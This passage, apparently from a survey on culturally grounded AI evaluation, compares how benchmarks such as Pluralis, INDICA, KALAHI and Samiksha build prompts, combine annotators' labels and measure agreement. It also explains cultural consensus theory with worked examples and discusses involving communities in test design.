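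Regional teams wrote the prompts instead of adapting a list written for Western countries. The writers were paid workers in Singapore and India, and volunteer researchers in the other four places. Both groups combined a few fixed phrases, such as "Should I…" and "I am going to…", with images they found or generated, and explained why each combination would cause trouble locally. The team later used these explanations to sort the prompts by cause, such as religious insensitivity or tension between communities.

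The teams wrote the prompts in English first, and native speakers then translated them by hand. The Korean team made both a polite and a casual version, and rewrote some prompts as realistic social situations. There are 2,377 different prompts, not counting translations separately. Singapore supplied 1,000 of these, and nearly half of the total when translations are included, so an unweighted average over all the prompts would largely reflect Singapore.

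The images make the test more realistic but its results harder to interpret. A model may recommend the gift because it lacks information about the taboo or because it failed to recognise the clock. Parrish and colleagues found both kinds of failure.

### Separate labels for safety and appropriateness

Three bilingual people who had lived in the place rated replies to a sample of the prompts from three models, whose names the team withheld. Raters first checked that a reply was coherent. They then judged whether it was safe, meaning it did not encourage physical danger, material harm or anything illegal there. Separately, they judged whether it was appropriate, meaning it respected local values and customs. They could answer "unsure" to either question if they explained why. They also rated the severity of any problem from 1 to 5. The majority label went into the answer key.

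A reply that encourages someone to give the clock is safe but inappropriate, while one that encourages a traveller to pack an e-cigarette for Singapore is unsafe, because importing e-cigarettes there is illegal. If replies were labelled only for safety, the advice about the clock would count as a success.

One model gave no unsafe replies to the English prompts from Pakistan, but 41% of its replies were inappropriate. These figures are very rough. An LLM judge produced them, and the Pakistani scores are all close to multiples of one-sixteenth or one-seventeenth, which suggests that each is based on 16 or 17 replies.

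The human labels apply only to the replies that people read, so Parrish and colleagues needed another way to rate replies from new models. They used several models as judges and tuned the judges' instructions on the human labels. For the tested models that rarely broke the rules, the judges still missed roughly two-thirds of the violations that people had found. The team therefore recommends the judges for sorting and analysing replies, but not as a replacement for local raters. Grading with an IndQA rubric also requires a judge, but that judge receives an expert's criteria for the specific question.

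### Measuring agreement with Krippendorff's alpha

If all three raters call nearly every reply appropriate, they will agree most of the time even if they aren't paying attention. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is the share of label pairs on the same reply that differ. The expected disagreement is the share that would differ if someone randomly reassigned all the labels across the replies. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For severity ratings, a version of the formula treats ratings of 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5.

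Suppose three people rate 100 replies, all agree on 80 and split two to one on the other 20. In each split, two of the three pairs of raters disagree, so the observed disagreement is 0.2 × ⅔ = 0.133. For that level of disagreement, alpha depends on how common each label is.

| | All say appropriate | All say inappropriate | Split | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels equally common | 40 | 40 | 20 (10 each way) | 0.502 | 0.73 |
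| "Inappropriate" rare | 75 | 5 | 20 (most say appropriate) | 0.207 | 0.36 |

The raters disagree equally often in both cases, but alpha is only half as high when inappropriate replies are rare. A low alpha can therefore come partly from the models' behaviour.

In Pluralis, alpha ranges from 0.35 to 1.00. These figures cover the labels for both safety and appropriateness.

| Place | Raters | Alpha |
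|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Volunteers | Above 0.91 |
| Singapore | 15 vendor-recruited raters, in Malay and Tamil groups | Above 0.91 |
| South Korea, English prompts | 9 vendor-recruited raters | Above 0.9 |
| South Korea, Korean prompts | 9 members of the research team | About 0.5 |
| India | 12 vendor-recruited raters, four per language | 0.35–0.65 |
| Pakistan and Taiwan | Volunteers | 0.35–0.65 |

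### Poor annotation or real variety?

Low agreement between raters can mean that they were careless, that the instructions were unclear, or that local people really do disagree about what is polite. Parrish and colleagues favour the last explanation, and take the figures as evidence that one label can't represent a whole country. India, with its many religions, languages and regions, seems to fit this explanation well.

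The makeup of the rater groups weakens the case that social variety is the main cause of disagreement. All the Hindi and Tamil raters whose religion the team recorded were Hindu, so religious differences can't explain disagreements within those groups. In South Korea, eight of the nine people who rated the Korean prompts were graduate students, and the group's median age was 27. Such similar raters should have agreed more than the older, more mixed group that rated the English prompts, but they agreed much less. The Korean wording may have brought out finer points of manners, or the graduate students may have been more willing to find fault. The figures can't separate these explanations because both the language and the raters changed.

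High agreement among raters doesn't prove that an answer key is right. Singapore's raters came from Malay and Tamil groups, and the team acknowledges that it left out the Chinese community, which makes up about three-quarters of Singapore's residents. Three raters could all agree that a clock is a fine present because none of them grew up with the Chinese taboo against giving one. The procedure for settling on final labels also differed from place to place, which makes the figures hard to compare.

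A team could learn more by giving raters some of the same replies again a few weeks later. Raters who contradict their own earlier labels were probably careless or unsure what the labels meant. If two raters each repeat their earlier labels and still disagree with each other, they probably follow different norms. Pluralis raters also recorded which kind of norm an inappropriate reply had broken, so researchers could check whether disagreements cluster around subjects such as religion or etiquette.

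### When experts select from a model's drafts

Writing every item by hand is slow. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had language models draft the items for *XL-SafetyBench* and native speakers choose among them. The benchmark covers ten countries, including France, Türkiye, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. Of its 5,500 cases, 4,500 are attempts to trick a model into helping with something harmful, such as a local type of fraud. Only 1,000 concern cultural sensitivity, 100 for each country.

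For the cultural cases, a model searched the web and proposed 95 local taboos or legal traps per country. A second model checked them, and two native speakers ranked those that remained. The best 20 went into the benchmark, so a country's score depends on just 20 taboos. Models then wrote scenarios that mention the problem only in passing, and the native speakers chose five for each taboo. In one from Türkiye, where throwing bread away is disrespectful, the user asks for help with a larger task and mentions planning to throw some away.

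All 20 native speakers had lived in the country for at least 15 years and had a degree and relevant expertise. Half were also authors of the paper. They see only the taboos that the model proposes, so they can reject any it made up, but real taboos it missed stay missing. These are most likely to be customs that people rarely write about online, which Pluralis's regional teams could include from their own experience.

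The two native speakers agreed on 92.7% to 98.1% of yes-or-no decisions about whether a draft was valid. These percentages can't be compared with Pluralis's alphas, because they aren't corrected for chance agreement. In the invented example where inappropriate replies were rare, pairs of raters agreed 87% of the time, but alpha was only 0.36. When the native speakers rated the drafts, their weighted kappa, a two-rater measure that corrects for chance, was about 0.5. They agreed more about which drafts were bad than about which of the good ones were best.

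Choi and colleagues also found that models that resist harmful requests don't always detect cultural problems, which supports keeping the two scores separate. Their LLM judge matched human labels on 87.6% of a sample of 350 cultural cases, but it gives credit only when a reply explicitly points out the problem. For example, chrysanthemums signify death in France. A model that suggests roses instead for a thank-you bouquet there, without explaining why, would get no credit, though Pluralis's raters would probably call its reply appropriate.

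## Combining answers when people disagree

Any dataset with more than one annotator per item needs a rule for combining their answers, and that rule determines whose answers go into the answer key. Choi and colleagues dropped a draft from XL-SafetyBench if either of the two native speakers rejected it on any yes-or-no check. Other teams use the majority answer or keep every answer they collect.

### Five rules applied to the same answers

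Suppose five people from an invented country answer three questions.

| Person | Home | Present for a newborn | Drink for a guest | New Year's dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Coast | Clothes | Tea | Rice |
| Ben | Coast | Clothes | Tea | Rice |
| Carla | Coast | Clothes | Tea | Noodles |
| David | Mountains | Silver | Tea | Barley |
| Emil | Mountains | Silver | Buttermilk | Barley |

The five rules in common use give these keys:

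| Rule | Present | Drink | Dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | Clothes | Tea | Tie: rice and barley |
| Agreement threshold (four of five) | None | Tea | None |
| Accepted set with frequencies | Clothes 3, silver 2 | Tea 4, buttermilk 1 | Rice 2, barley 2, noodles 1 |
| Response distribution | 60%, 40% | 80%, 20% | 40%, 40%, 20% |
| Weighted by competence | Clothes (84%) | Tea (97%) | Rice (62%) |

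A majority vote removes silver and buttermilk, and can't settle the New Year's dish. The same people are often outvoted. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups consistently considered unsafe some material that the majority had labelled safe. With a very small panel, though, nobody can tell a minority view from a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which examines a hate-speech dataset with three annotators per post, notes that a two-to-one split could just mean that one person misread the post. The low agreement among some of Pluralis's raters was hard to interpret for the same reason.

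The four-of-five threshold also removes buttermilk, but with the silver present it drops the whole question. That removes clothes as well, so the finished test doesn't cover a subject on which the coast and the mountains differ.

This table compares the four-of-five rule, which CulturalBench also uses, with two rules for smaller panels. It gives the chance that a randomly chosen panel accepts a custom, given the share of the population that would confirm it.

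| Rule | 80% would confirm | 50% would confirm | 20% would confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two | 64% | 25% | 4% |
| Two of three | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Four of five | 74% | 19% | 1% |

*ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the two-of-three rule, the most lenient in the table. Annotators checked whether each norm binds everyone or belongs to one culture, and the team kept 3,323 of 4,345 candidates. The team also published all three votes on each norm, so other researchers can apply a stricter rule. That would change little, because in every group of countries the annotators were unanimous on at least 98.6% of the culture-specific norms it kept. But these annotators were confirming a label someone had already proposed. When two people labelled 100 norms from scratch, their kappa was 0.78, which means they agreed on roughly 89 of them if the two labels were equally common.

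The accepted set keeps every answer, and the frequency of each answer affects the score only if the researchers use it. For example, they could require at least two votes per answer, which would remove buttermilk and noodles. A model that recommends silver to a visitor on the coast still gets full marks.

The response distribution also keeps every answer, but because each question has its own distribution, it doesn't show which answers came from the same person. For example, it doesn't show that the two people who give silver also eat barley. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) simplifies the distribution further by taking the weighted share of survey respondents on the "for" side of each question. This keeps the size of the minority but not how strongly anyone feels.

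The last rule gives each person a competence score based on how often they agree with the others, then weights their answers in proportion to that score. Here the scores are 0.98 for Ana and Ben, 0.69 for Carla, 0.40 for David and 0.10 for Emil. Silver and barley both fall from 40% to 16%, and rice wins what had been a tie.

### Five regions of India

*Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026) provides a real counterpart to the invented country. It introduces INDICA, a benchmark built to test whether everyday customs in India are national or regional. The researchers divided the country into North, South, East, West and Central, and used Prolific to recruit five people for each region who had spent most of their lives there. Each person answered the same 611 questions in their own words, producing 15,275 answers.

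The questions cover eight subjects, including food, clothing, festivals and traffic, which the team chose from a standard anthropological classification. They wrote a few examples for each topic, had GPT-4 write more, and reviewed the results by hand. Every question began with "In your region".

A region got a reference answer when at least four of its five people said the same thing. The team kept the 515 of 611 questions for which at least one region reached that threshold. These questions have 1,630 regional answers in total, just over three per question. People agreed most often in the West, which has answers to 354 questions, and least often in the East, which has answers to 276.

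According to the paper's abstract, only 39.4% of questions produced agreement across all five regions. That is 52 of the 132 questions for which every region had an answer. Those 52 are about 10% of the benchmark's 515 questions.

| Result | Questions | Share of 515 |
|---|---|---|
| All five regions have an answer, and it is the same | 52 | 10% |
| All five regions have an answer, but they differ | 80 | 16% |
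| At least one region has no answer | 383 | 74% |

The paper's breakdown by subject uses the larger base. It gives 22.6% for traffic and 1.8% for festivals and rituals, which is two questions out of 109. (An appendix has different totals, with 49 agreements among 106 questions.)

A single national key is therefore safe for about 10% of questions. It would be wrong in at least one region for another 16%. For example, new parents most commonly receive jewellery in the North, bangles in the South and clothes in the East and West. Stores offer discounts at Diwali in most of the country, but at Durga Puja in the East.

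The remaining 74% are harder to interpret, because a missing answer is not evidence of a different custom. In the North, East and West, people touch or pat their stomachs to show that they are full. The dataset has no answer for the South and Central regions, but people there may well do the same. The threshold alone would produce many such gaps. If 80% of people in every region follow a custom, each region has a 74% chance of reaching the threshold of four out of five, but the chance that all five regions reach it is only 22% (0.74 to the fifth power), so most such customs would fail the test even though they are equally common throughout India.

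The definition of "the same answer" matters just as much. GPT-4o first compared the answers, and two of the researchers then checked every case. GPT-4o found agreement in 88% of the comparisons between two regions, but the researchers found it in only 59%. For example, they counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers to a question about festive fabrics. A more lenient team could have used the same data to describe India as fairly uniform.

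The two researchers agreed with each other every time, but both could see GPT-4o's verdict. In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on data annotation, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) report that people who check a machine's plausible suggestion tend to confirm it. Madhusudan and colleagues overruled GPT-4o on 29% of the comparisons between regions, so they didn't simply accept its judgments there. They overruled it on 7.6% of the comparisons within regions, which are the source of the reference answers.

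Pooling all 25 people's answers would have hidden much of the variation between regions. With a national threshold of 80%, an answer given by everyone in four regions could reach the 20 votes needed, even if all five people in the remaining region gave a different answer.

The team also tested eight models. When the question named the region, between 13.4% and 20.9% of replies were fully correct. The scoring was strict. A reply that added true but unrequested details got only half marks, which accounted for 89 of the 100 half-right replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the team examined. A second test used 79 multiple-choice questions that left out the region and offered different regions' answers as options. All eight models favoured Central India and, to a lesser extent, the North. They chose Central India's answers 1.25 to 1.46 times as often as chance would predict. A national answer key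 would probably hide this bias, because North and Central India agree with each other more often than any other pair of regions and would often supply the majority answer.

### Inferring who knows the answers

Anthropologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. A researcher in an unfamiliar place doesn't know the right answers or which informants know them. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) proposed working out both at once from the pattern of agreement among informants' answers, a method now known as cultural consensus theory. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) compares it to writing the answer key for a test while grading the people who took it.

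Romney and colleagues explain the idea with tennis. If you ask a group of people about the rules, the players will agree with one another more than the non-players do, because the players know the answers while the non-players make different guesses. Frequent agreement with others is therefore a sign of knowledge.

The theory makes three assumptions. There is one set of correct answers for everyone in the group, people answer independently, and each person is equally likely to know the answer to any of the questions. That likelihood is the person's competence, D. Someone who doesn't know guesses at random among the L options. Two people, i and j, then give the same answer with probability

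match = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) / L

because they are certain to match when both know the answer, and otherwise match with probability 1/L. For true-or-false questions L is 2, so

DᵢDⱼ = 2 × match − 1

The right-hand side contains only things that a researcher can count. Four people form six pairs, which gives six equations for four unknown competences.

### Four students and 40 questions

Romney and colleagues tried this on a quiz of 40 true-or-false general-knowledge statements with known answers. From 41 students, they picked two who did well and two who did badly. The table shows how many answers each pair had in common, with 2 × match − 1 in brackets.

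| | Student 5 | Student 9 | Student 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 2 | 27 (0.35) | 25 (0.25) | 22 (0.10) |
| Student 5 | | 34 (0.70) | 21 (0.05) |
| Student 9 | | | 23 (0.15) |

Students 5 and 9 gave the same answer to 34 of the 40 questions, a proportion of 0.85, and 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.70.

The numbers in brackets form the agreement matrix. The next step is to find one number per student, called a loading, so that the product of any two students' loadings is as close as possible to their entry in the matrix. This is a form of factor analysis, and the solution is essentially the first eigenvector, the single pattern that accounts for more of the matrix than any other.

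| | Student 2 | Student 5 | Student 9 | Student 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence, from agreement alone | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| Competence, from the real answers | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Weight | 0.75 | 2.94 | 1.99 | 0.24 |

For students 5 and 9, the product is 0.90 × 0.76 = 0.68, close to the observed 0.70. The estimates are also close to the students' true scores, though the calculation did not use the real answers.

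Each student's vote counts toward the key with weight ln[(1 + D) / (1 − D)], where ln is the natural logarithm. This weight rises steeply as D approaches 1. If student 5 says "true" and the other three say "false", "false" wins by only 2.98 to 2.94 because of student 5's high D.

The weighted key was right on 37 of the 40 questions. On 30 questions, at least three students agreed and the majority was always right, so the weights made no difference. The other ten were two-to-two ties. The weighted vote got seven of these right, compared with about five expected from tossing a coin.

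With all 41 students, the correlation between estimated and true competence was 0.93, and the key was right on 39 questions. The exception was a false statement that an actor named Burton had starred in *Spartacus*. Most students believed it, and the method could not detect the error.

### Testing for a single shared culture

A majority vote produces an answer key even when people don't share a set of answers, so cultural consensus theory checks whether they do. Each eigenvector of the agreement matrix represents a pattern of agreement, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the total agreement that pattern explains. If everyone draws on the same answers, one pattern should explain most of the agreement, so the first eigenvalue should be several times the second. Researchers now commonly require a ratio above 3. Romney and colleagues also require every loading to be positive, apart from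 chance variation. In the quiz, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of about 5.

Their third example shows why the check is useful. Weller had asked people in a Guatemalan town to classify 27 diseases as contagious or not, and as needing hot or cold remedies. On contagion, the first pattern explained 69% of the variation and the second 8%. Estimated competence averaged 0.82, and the method classified every disease with near certainty. On hot and cold remedies, the first two patterns explained 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative loadings. Romney and colleagues concluded that these people did not share a system of beliefs about hot and cold, although many scholars had described one in Latin America. A majority vote would still have produced an answer key, with cancer and diabetes marked as not needing cold remedies by 12 votes to 11.

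The invented country fails the test too. Its first two eigenvalues are about 2.8 and 1.5 (counting each person as agreeing fully with themselves), a ratio of 1.8. By the theory's standard, the researchers should not have used competence weights to make one key for Ana, Ben, Carla, David and Emil. They could instead make separate keys for the coast and the mountains. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) extends the theory to allow several answer keys, which is useful when researchers don't know in advance which people share a key.

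*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) points out that the method can't be applied to a single question, because it has to estimate competence from several questions on one topic. It would suit datasets in which the same few people answer every question, as they did in each region for INDICA, but five people may be too few. Romney and colleagues calculate that if average competence is 0.7, it takes nine people to settle 95% of true-or-false questions with 99% confidence. Open questions need fewer people, because two people are unlikely to guess the same answer.

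Passing the test shows that the informants share a set of answers, but other people in their country may not share them. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) had language models play four people from each of 20 countries and respond to 310 moral dilemmas. Every country passed, with a median ratio above 22. The four characters for each country came from the same model, so they would agree with one another whether or not real people in that country do.

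### Models that agree more than people do

In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied cultural consensus theory to the World Values Survey. They chose five countries with little ethnic diversity (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) and five with a lot (Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States), and sorted 146 questions into 12 domains. Ten models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen, predicted how someone from each country would answer. Each model received six wordings of the prompt, which produced 60 sets of answers per country.

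For each country and domain, they calculated one consensus key from the people's answers and another from the models' answers. They compared the two keys, and how much of the variation the first pattern explained in each group. A positive difference in explained variation (models minus people) means the models agreed with one another more than the people did.

| Domain | Keys match, diverse countries | Extra agreement among models | Keys match, less diverse countries | Extra agreement among models |
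|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 100% | +17 points | 80% | +18 points |
| Corruption | 80% | +23 points | 88% | +12 points |
| Science and technology | 36% | +20 points | 48% | +15 points |
| Economic values | 28% | +14 points | 32% | +8 points |
| Ethical values | 34% | −10 points | 50% | −22 points |
| Happiness and well-being | 44% | −3 points | 36% | −31 points |

The models agreed with one another more than people did in 10 of the 12 domains in the diverse countries and in 8 of the 12 in the others. On religion and corruption, they mostly found the right answer but made it look more widely held than it is. Science and technology was worse, because the models agreed on an answer key that usually differed from the people's, so their agreement there would be a misleading sign of a reliable key.

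Some of the extra agreement arises because survey respondents gave their own views, while the models predicted a typical person's. If 60 well-informed Peruvians had to say what a typical Peruvian thinks, they would probably also agree with each other more than Peruvians giving their own opinions do. The 60 sets of answers are also not independent, since each model supplied six of them.

Hardship explains the happiness result more simply than culture does. The questions listed for that domain ask whether the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine, shelter or income in the past year, or felt unsafe at home. People in Japan or Germany give similar answers mainly because few of them have had these problems. Happiness was also the only domain in which the gap differed clearly between the two groups of countries after the researchers corrected for making 12 comparisons.

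### Competence as agreement with the majority

In some domains, models had higher competence scores than the country's average resident. Pothugunta and Lalor warn against reading this as better cultural knowledge, because the score measures only how close a respondent is to the majority pattern.

For the quiz, agreement was a good guide to knowledge because each statement was either true or false. Some evidence suggests that it also works for specialised cultural knowledge. Romney and colleagues cite a study of a Mexican town in which healers and older women agreed about diseases more than other women did. But a question about values has no right answer, so disagreement doesn't show ignorance. An atheist in a religious country would get a low score even if she reported her own beliefs accurately. Romney and colleagues restrict their method to shared beliefs and say that data on preferences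 need other kinds of models. Munir and colleagues object more broadly to statistical methods that treat people as faulty instruments and their differing views as error.

Competence scores also depend on who takes part. David and Emil scored low because only two of the five people came from the mountains. If the researchers had recruited four people from the mountains and one from the coast, the people from the mountains would have scored high. Weighting answers by competence therefore amplifies the effect of any imbalance in recruitment.

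### When a dissenter gets full weight

Pothugunta and Lalor's version can also make the opposite mistake. It measures agreement by the correlation between two people's answers and converts the absolute value of each loading into a weight. Taking the absolute value is practical because an eigenvector's overall sign is arbitrary and software may return every loading as negative. But it also removes the difference between someone who follows the consensus and someone who consistently opposes it.

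Suppose three people answer four questions identically on a scale from 1 to 4, and a fourth always takes the other side.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Loading | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Dissenter | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Weighted average | 3.25 | 1.75 | 3.25 | 1.75 | | |
| Rounded key | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | | |

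The dissenter gets the same weight as everyone else, and the answer key consists of answers that nobody gave. The first pattern also explains 100% of the variation, so these four people appear to be in perfect consensus. A country split into two equal camps with opposite views would look just as united, and its answer key would lie halfway between the two views.

Real respondents rarely oppose one another so neatly, and Pothugunta and Lalor do not report how many had negative loadings, so the effect on their results is unknown. A researcher can easily check for this by flipping the signs of the whole eigenvector if most of its loadings are negative, then counting the people whose loadings are still negative. A few such people may be careless or unusual, but a large group, like the 11 of 23 in Guatemala, means that the country needs more than one answer key or that the question has no shared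 answer.

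## Designing the test together with communities

Voting rules and competence weights can only combine answers to questions already chosen. In INDICA, for example, residents of five Indian regions supplied every answer, but the researchers and GPT-4 wrote the questions. In co-design, the people a test is about also help decide its topics, items or criteria.

*Whose Facts Count?* (2026) criticises two well-known tests, SimpleQA and Arena, because communities in the Global South had no say in the topics, the criteria or what counts as correct. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, and Arena is a website where visitors vote for the better of two chatbot replies. Arena shows that large numbers of people can take part in a test without having much control over it.

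### Five kinds of control

Participants can help decide a test's topics, its questions, the criteria for a good answer, the scoring, and who may use the data and for what. Three projects divide these decisions differently. Montalan and colleagues built KALAHI with Filipino speakers in 2024. In *Samiksha*, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues describe a much larger benchmark for India. Its makers are Karya, which pays people in India for data work; the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which promotes public involvement in AI; and Microsoft Research India. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) worked with people in two Indian states and with blind and low-vision people in the UK.

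| | KALAHI | Samiksha | Image rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | Four native speakers, starting from search trends | Researchers set four domains, civil society organisations suggested themes | Researchers who belong to the communities |
| Questions | The same four speakers, with changes from focus groups | Paid data workers | Researchers |
| Criteria | Researchers defined a good answer, speakers wrote the answers | Researchers, using the organisations' advice | Participants suggested them, researchers selected |
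| Scoring | Automatic | Data workers and LLM judges | A researcher and an LLM judge |
| Release | Researchers | Project partners | Researchers |

Communities' control over the grading criteria can matter more than their control over the questions. CIP's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* gives the example of a woman who writes, in a mixture of Hindi and English, that her husband sometimes hits her. She doesn't want him to go to jail, but asks what she can do for her safety. One reply, in English, correctly cites the section of the domestic violence law under which she can complain to an official. A rubric for legal accuracy would probably pass it. The replies CIP prefers use her mix of languages. One offers a confidential helpline, and another explains that, without sending her husband to jail, a court can order him not to harm her.

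### How focus groups changed KALAHI

Montalan and colleagues began with the most popular Google searches in the Philippines from 2018 to 2023. These were mostly for Covid news, translations and entertainment such as song lyrics, and covered too little of daily life. Four native speakers therefore suggested more topics in sessions with three linguists, then wrote 84 prompts with good and bad answers.

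The 17 people in the focus groups then reviewed the prompts and asked for more natural wording, more specific situations, and details such as the user's income. Their changes expanded the 84 prompts to 150. Three people later checked the finished test, and at least two of them chose the intended best answer on 94.7% of the prompts.

One prompt is from a parent who isn't rich and whose eight-year-old has severe flu. Montalan and colleagues consider "take the child to hospital" culturally irrelevant, because many families can't afford it, and approve of a reply that recommends rest, water and soft food. This fits their aim of capturing what an average Filipino would do, but that reply could be bad advice for a severely ill child. Health experts who took part in Samiksha warned that when a problem is urgent, a chatbot should not offer home remedies alongside advice to seek medical help, because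 frightened people may use the remedies as a reason to delay.

Even when local people help build the test, the organisers have to decide whether the answer key should contain what people usually do or what would help them most, and they have to decide this before asking anyone for answers. KALAHI notes that its picture of Filipino culture comes from people who spent most of their lives in Metro Manila, where hospitals may be expensive but are nearby.

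### Following one question through Samiksha

Samiksha began with interviews of 14 civil society organisations that work on health, law, finance or education. Each organisation chose a representative, and none was paid. Two researchers conducted each interview and took notes. The researchers then grouped the notes into eight themes per domain, such as access to primary healthcare, and wrote sample questions to guide data workers.

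The data workers, all native speakers, wrote questions they would actually ask an expert or a chatbot. One asked in Kannada what services the village's primary health centre provided and whether it performed surgery. A language expert checked that each question was clear, on topic and detailed enough, and didn't read like an exam question. The finished benchmark has 23,785 questions in ten Indian languages and Indian English, an average of about 540 for each combination of language and domain.

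The team put the questions to 17 models. One model answered the question about the health centre with general information about such centres, but wrote as if it were describing the one in the user's village. The raters, who were also native speakers, marked each reply for content, language, trustworthiness and local knowledge, and each mark became a score from 1 to 3. For content and language, a reply gets 3 if the rater ticks no faults, 2 for one fault and 1 for two or more. This table uses invented ratings for the Kannada reply.

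| Criterion | Invented rating | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Doesn't fully answer the question, and lacks important details | 1 |
| Language | No problems | 3 |
| Trustworthiness | Would trust it after checking | 2 |
| Local knowledge | Partial understanding of the local context | 2 |
| Average | | 2.0 |

Bhat and colleagues point out that the model couldn't know which village the user meant, and that it should have asked. Health organisations had also said that a chatbot should begin by asking for missing details. But a reply that only asks "Which village do you live in?" doesn't answer the question and lacks important details, so it would also get 1 for content. The rubric would therefore penalise what the organisations had asked for. The team plans separate tests for questions that depend on location.

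The same problem affects some of the Bengali questions. One user in India asked whether it was safe to pay an electricity bill online, and a model recommended payment services from Bangladesh, where most people also speak Bengali. The prompt didn't include the user's location, so the mistake is partly due to a flaw in the test.

Raters could also say they couldn't judge local knowledge because nobody would ask that question where they live. The scoring rules score this answer as −1. If the team averaged the four scores as the published formula states, a reply that was perfect on the other three criteria would get 2.0, while a reply that was also perfect on those three but showed no local understanding would get 2.5. Leaving the −1 out of the average would be safer.

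### What changed after the health pilot

In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) tried the method on health questions in the summer of 2025. They interviewed five organisations, and 15 data workers wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Then 23 people, including 12 of those workers, rated replies from three models.

The researchers had hoped that the organisations would supply both questions and ideal answers. The organisations were willing to help but had little time, so the interviews became open conversations. The team also decided not to write reference answers, because good ones would have taken a lot of expert time and the right answer to many questions depended on the user's circumstances. Samiksha's ground truth is therefore a set of human judgments about particular replies, and somebody has to judge each new model's replies from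 scratch.

Other changes came from the data workers' experience of the pilot.

| Pilot | Difficulty | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Workers judged whether replies seemed accurate | They weren't medical experts and found this hard | Workers say whether they would trust the reply |
| Workers rated relevance and completeness | Most replies got the top rating, and the reasons for lower ones were unclear | Workers tick specific faults |
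| Workers recorded a spoken explanation for every rating | This was slow and difficult | They explain only the rating for local knowledge |

Trust is easier to judge than accuracy, but a rater may fully trust a fluent reply that gives the wrong dose of a medicine. None of the four scores in the full version directly measures whether the medical or legal advice is correct.

Bhat and colleagues asked experts about accuracy and safety in workshops, but only 11 experts took part, they reviewed a small selection of replies, and no workshop covered law. CIP states that experts confirmed the data workers' judgments, but Bhat and colleagues give no rate of agreement between the two groups, so it is hard to tell how strong that confirmation was.

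The workshops were more useful for finding problems the scores had missed. An expert from Nagaland, in India's north-east, said models recommended courses in digital technology, while many young people there hope to move to a big city and train in beauty and spa work. Finance experts said models assumed users had access to a formal bank, though many people in the communities these experts serve borrow informally.

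### Where people and LLM judges disagreed

Native speakers made about 150,000 judgments of 14 models, after the team excluded three whose output was too poor or inconsistent. In some cases they rated a single reply, and in others they chose the better of two. Four language models then did the same tasks using the same criteria.

The team compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.27. Fourteen models make 91 pairs, so people and LLM judges agreed on the order of about 58 pairs and disagreed on 33. Two unrelated rankings of 14 models would fairly often agree that well by chance.

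The largest disagreement was about OpenAI's GPT-5.

| Who judged, and how | GPT-5's place | First place |
|---|---|---|
| People, one reply at a time | Last | Qwen3-235B-Instruct |
| People, choosing between two replies | Second | Gemma-3-27B-Instruct |
| LLM judges, one reply at a time | First | GPT-5 |
| LLM judges, choosing between two replies | First | GPT-5 |

Bhat and colleagues call this the "GPT-5 paradox" and suspect that LLM judges favour some pattern in GPT-5's writing. That may be true, but it can't be the whole explanation, because people also ranked GPT-5 near the top when they compared replies side by side, and first in Kannada and Telugu. Much of the paradox therefore comes from the difference between two ways of asking people. The form for single replies is largely a list of faults, and GPT-5's replies tended to be long and full of jargon. People can mark several faults in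 such a reply and still find it more useful than the alternative.

The models' scores were also close. The average scores people gave single replies ranged from 2.43 for GPT-5 to 2.68 for the best model, so a slightly different rubric could change much of the ranking.

When people compared two replies, they called both bad 23.8% of the time and both good only 0.6% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with those high averages. Perhaps they judged more harshly when they could see an alternative, but the result is odd enough that the team should check whether someone swapped the two labels.

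Bhat and colleagues gave the LLM judges no extra information about the local context, and say the judges can't be expected to assess local knowledge meaningfully. Yet the judges gave local knowledge their highest average score of the four criteria, 2.72. When people did the scoring, the models differed most on this criterion.

The pilot had found a similar pattern in the scores of individual replies. The two LLM judges' scores had a correlation of 0.40 with each other, but about 0.13 with people's scores. Agreement between automated judges is therefore weak evidence that either is right. Pothugunta and Lalor similarly found that models agreed with one another more than survey respondents did.

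In the full study, the team gave two judges examples of human ratings to imitate. For one judge, Kendall's tau rose by 80% and GPT-5 fell from first to sixth. The examples came only from cases where both human raters had fully agreed, so they may help less with replies people disagree about.

### Turning workshop remarks into criteria

*The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests of how AI depicts non-Western cultures are "thin", meaning that they apply a simplified idea of good representation that ignores context and how people define their own representation. Qadri and colleagues drew on workshops in South Asia about how people interpret AI-generated images of their own cultures to develop a "thick" alternative, which relies on discussion and on measures built with the communities.

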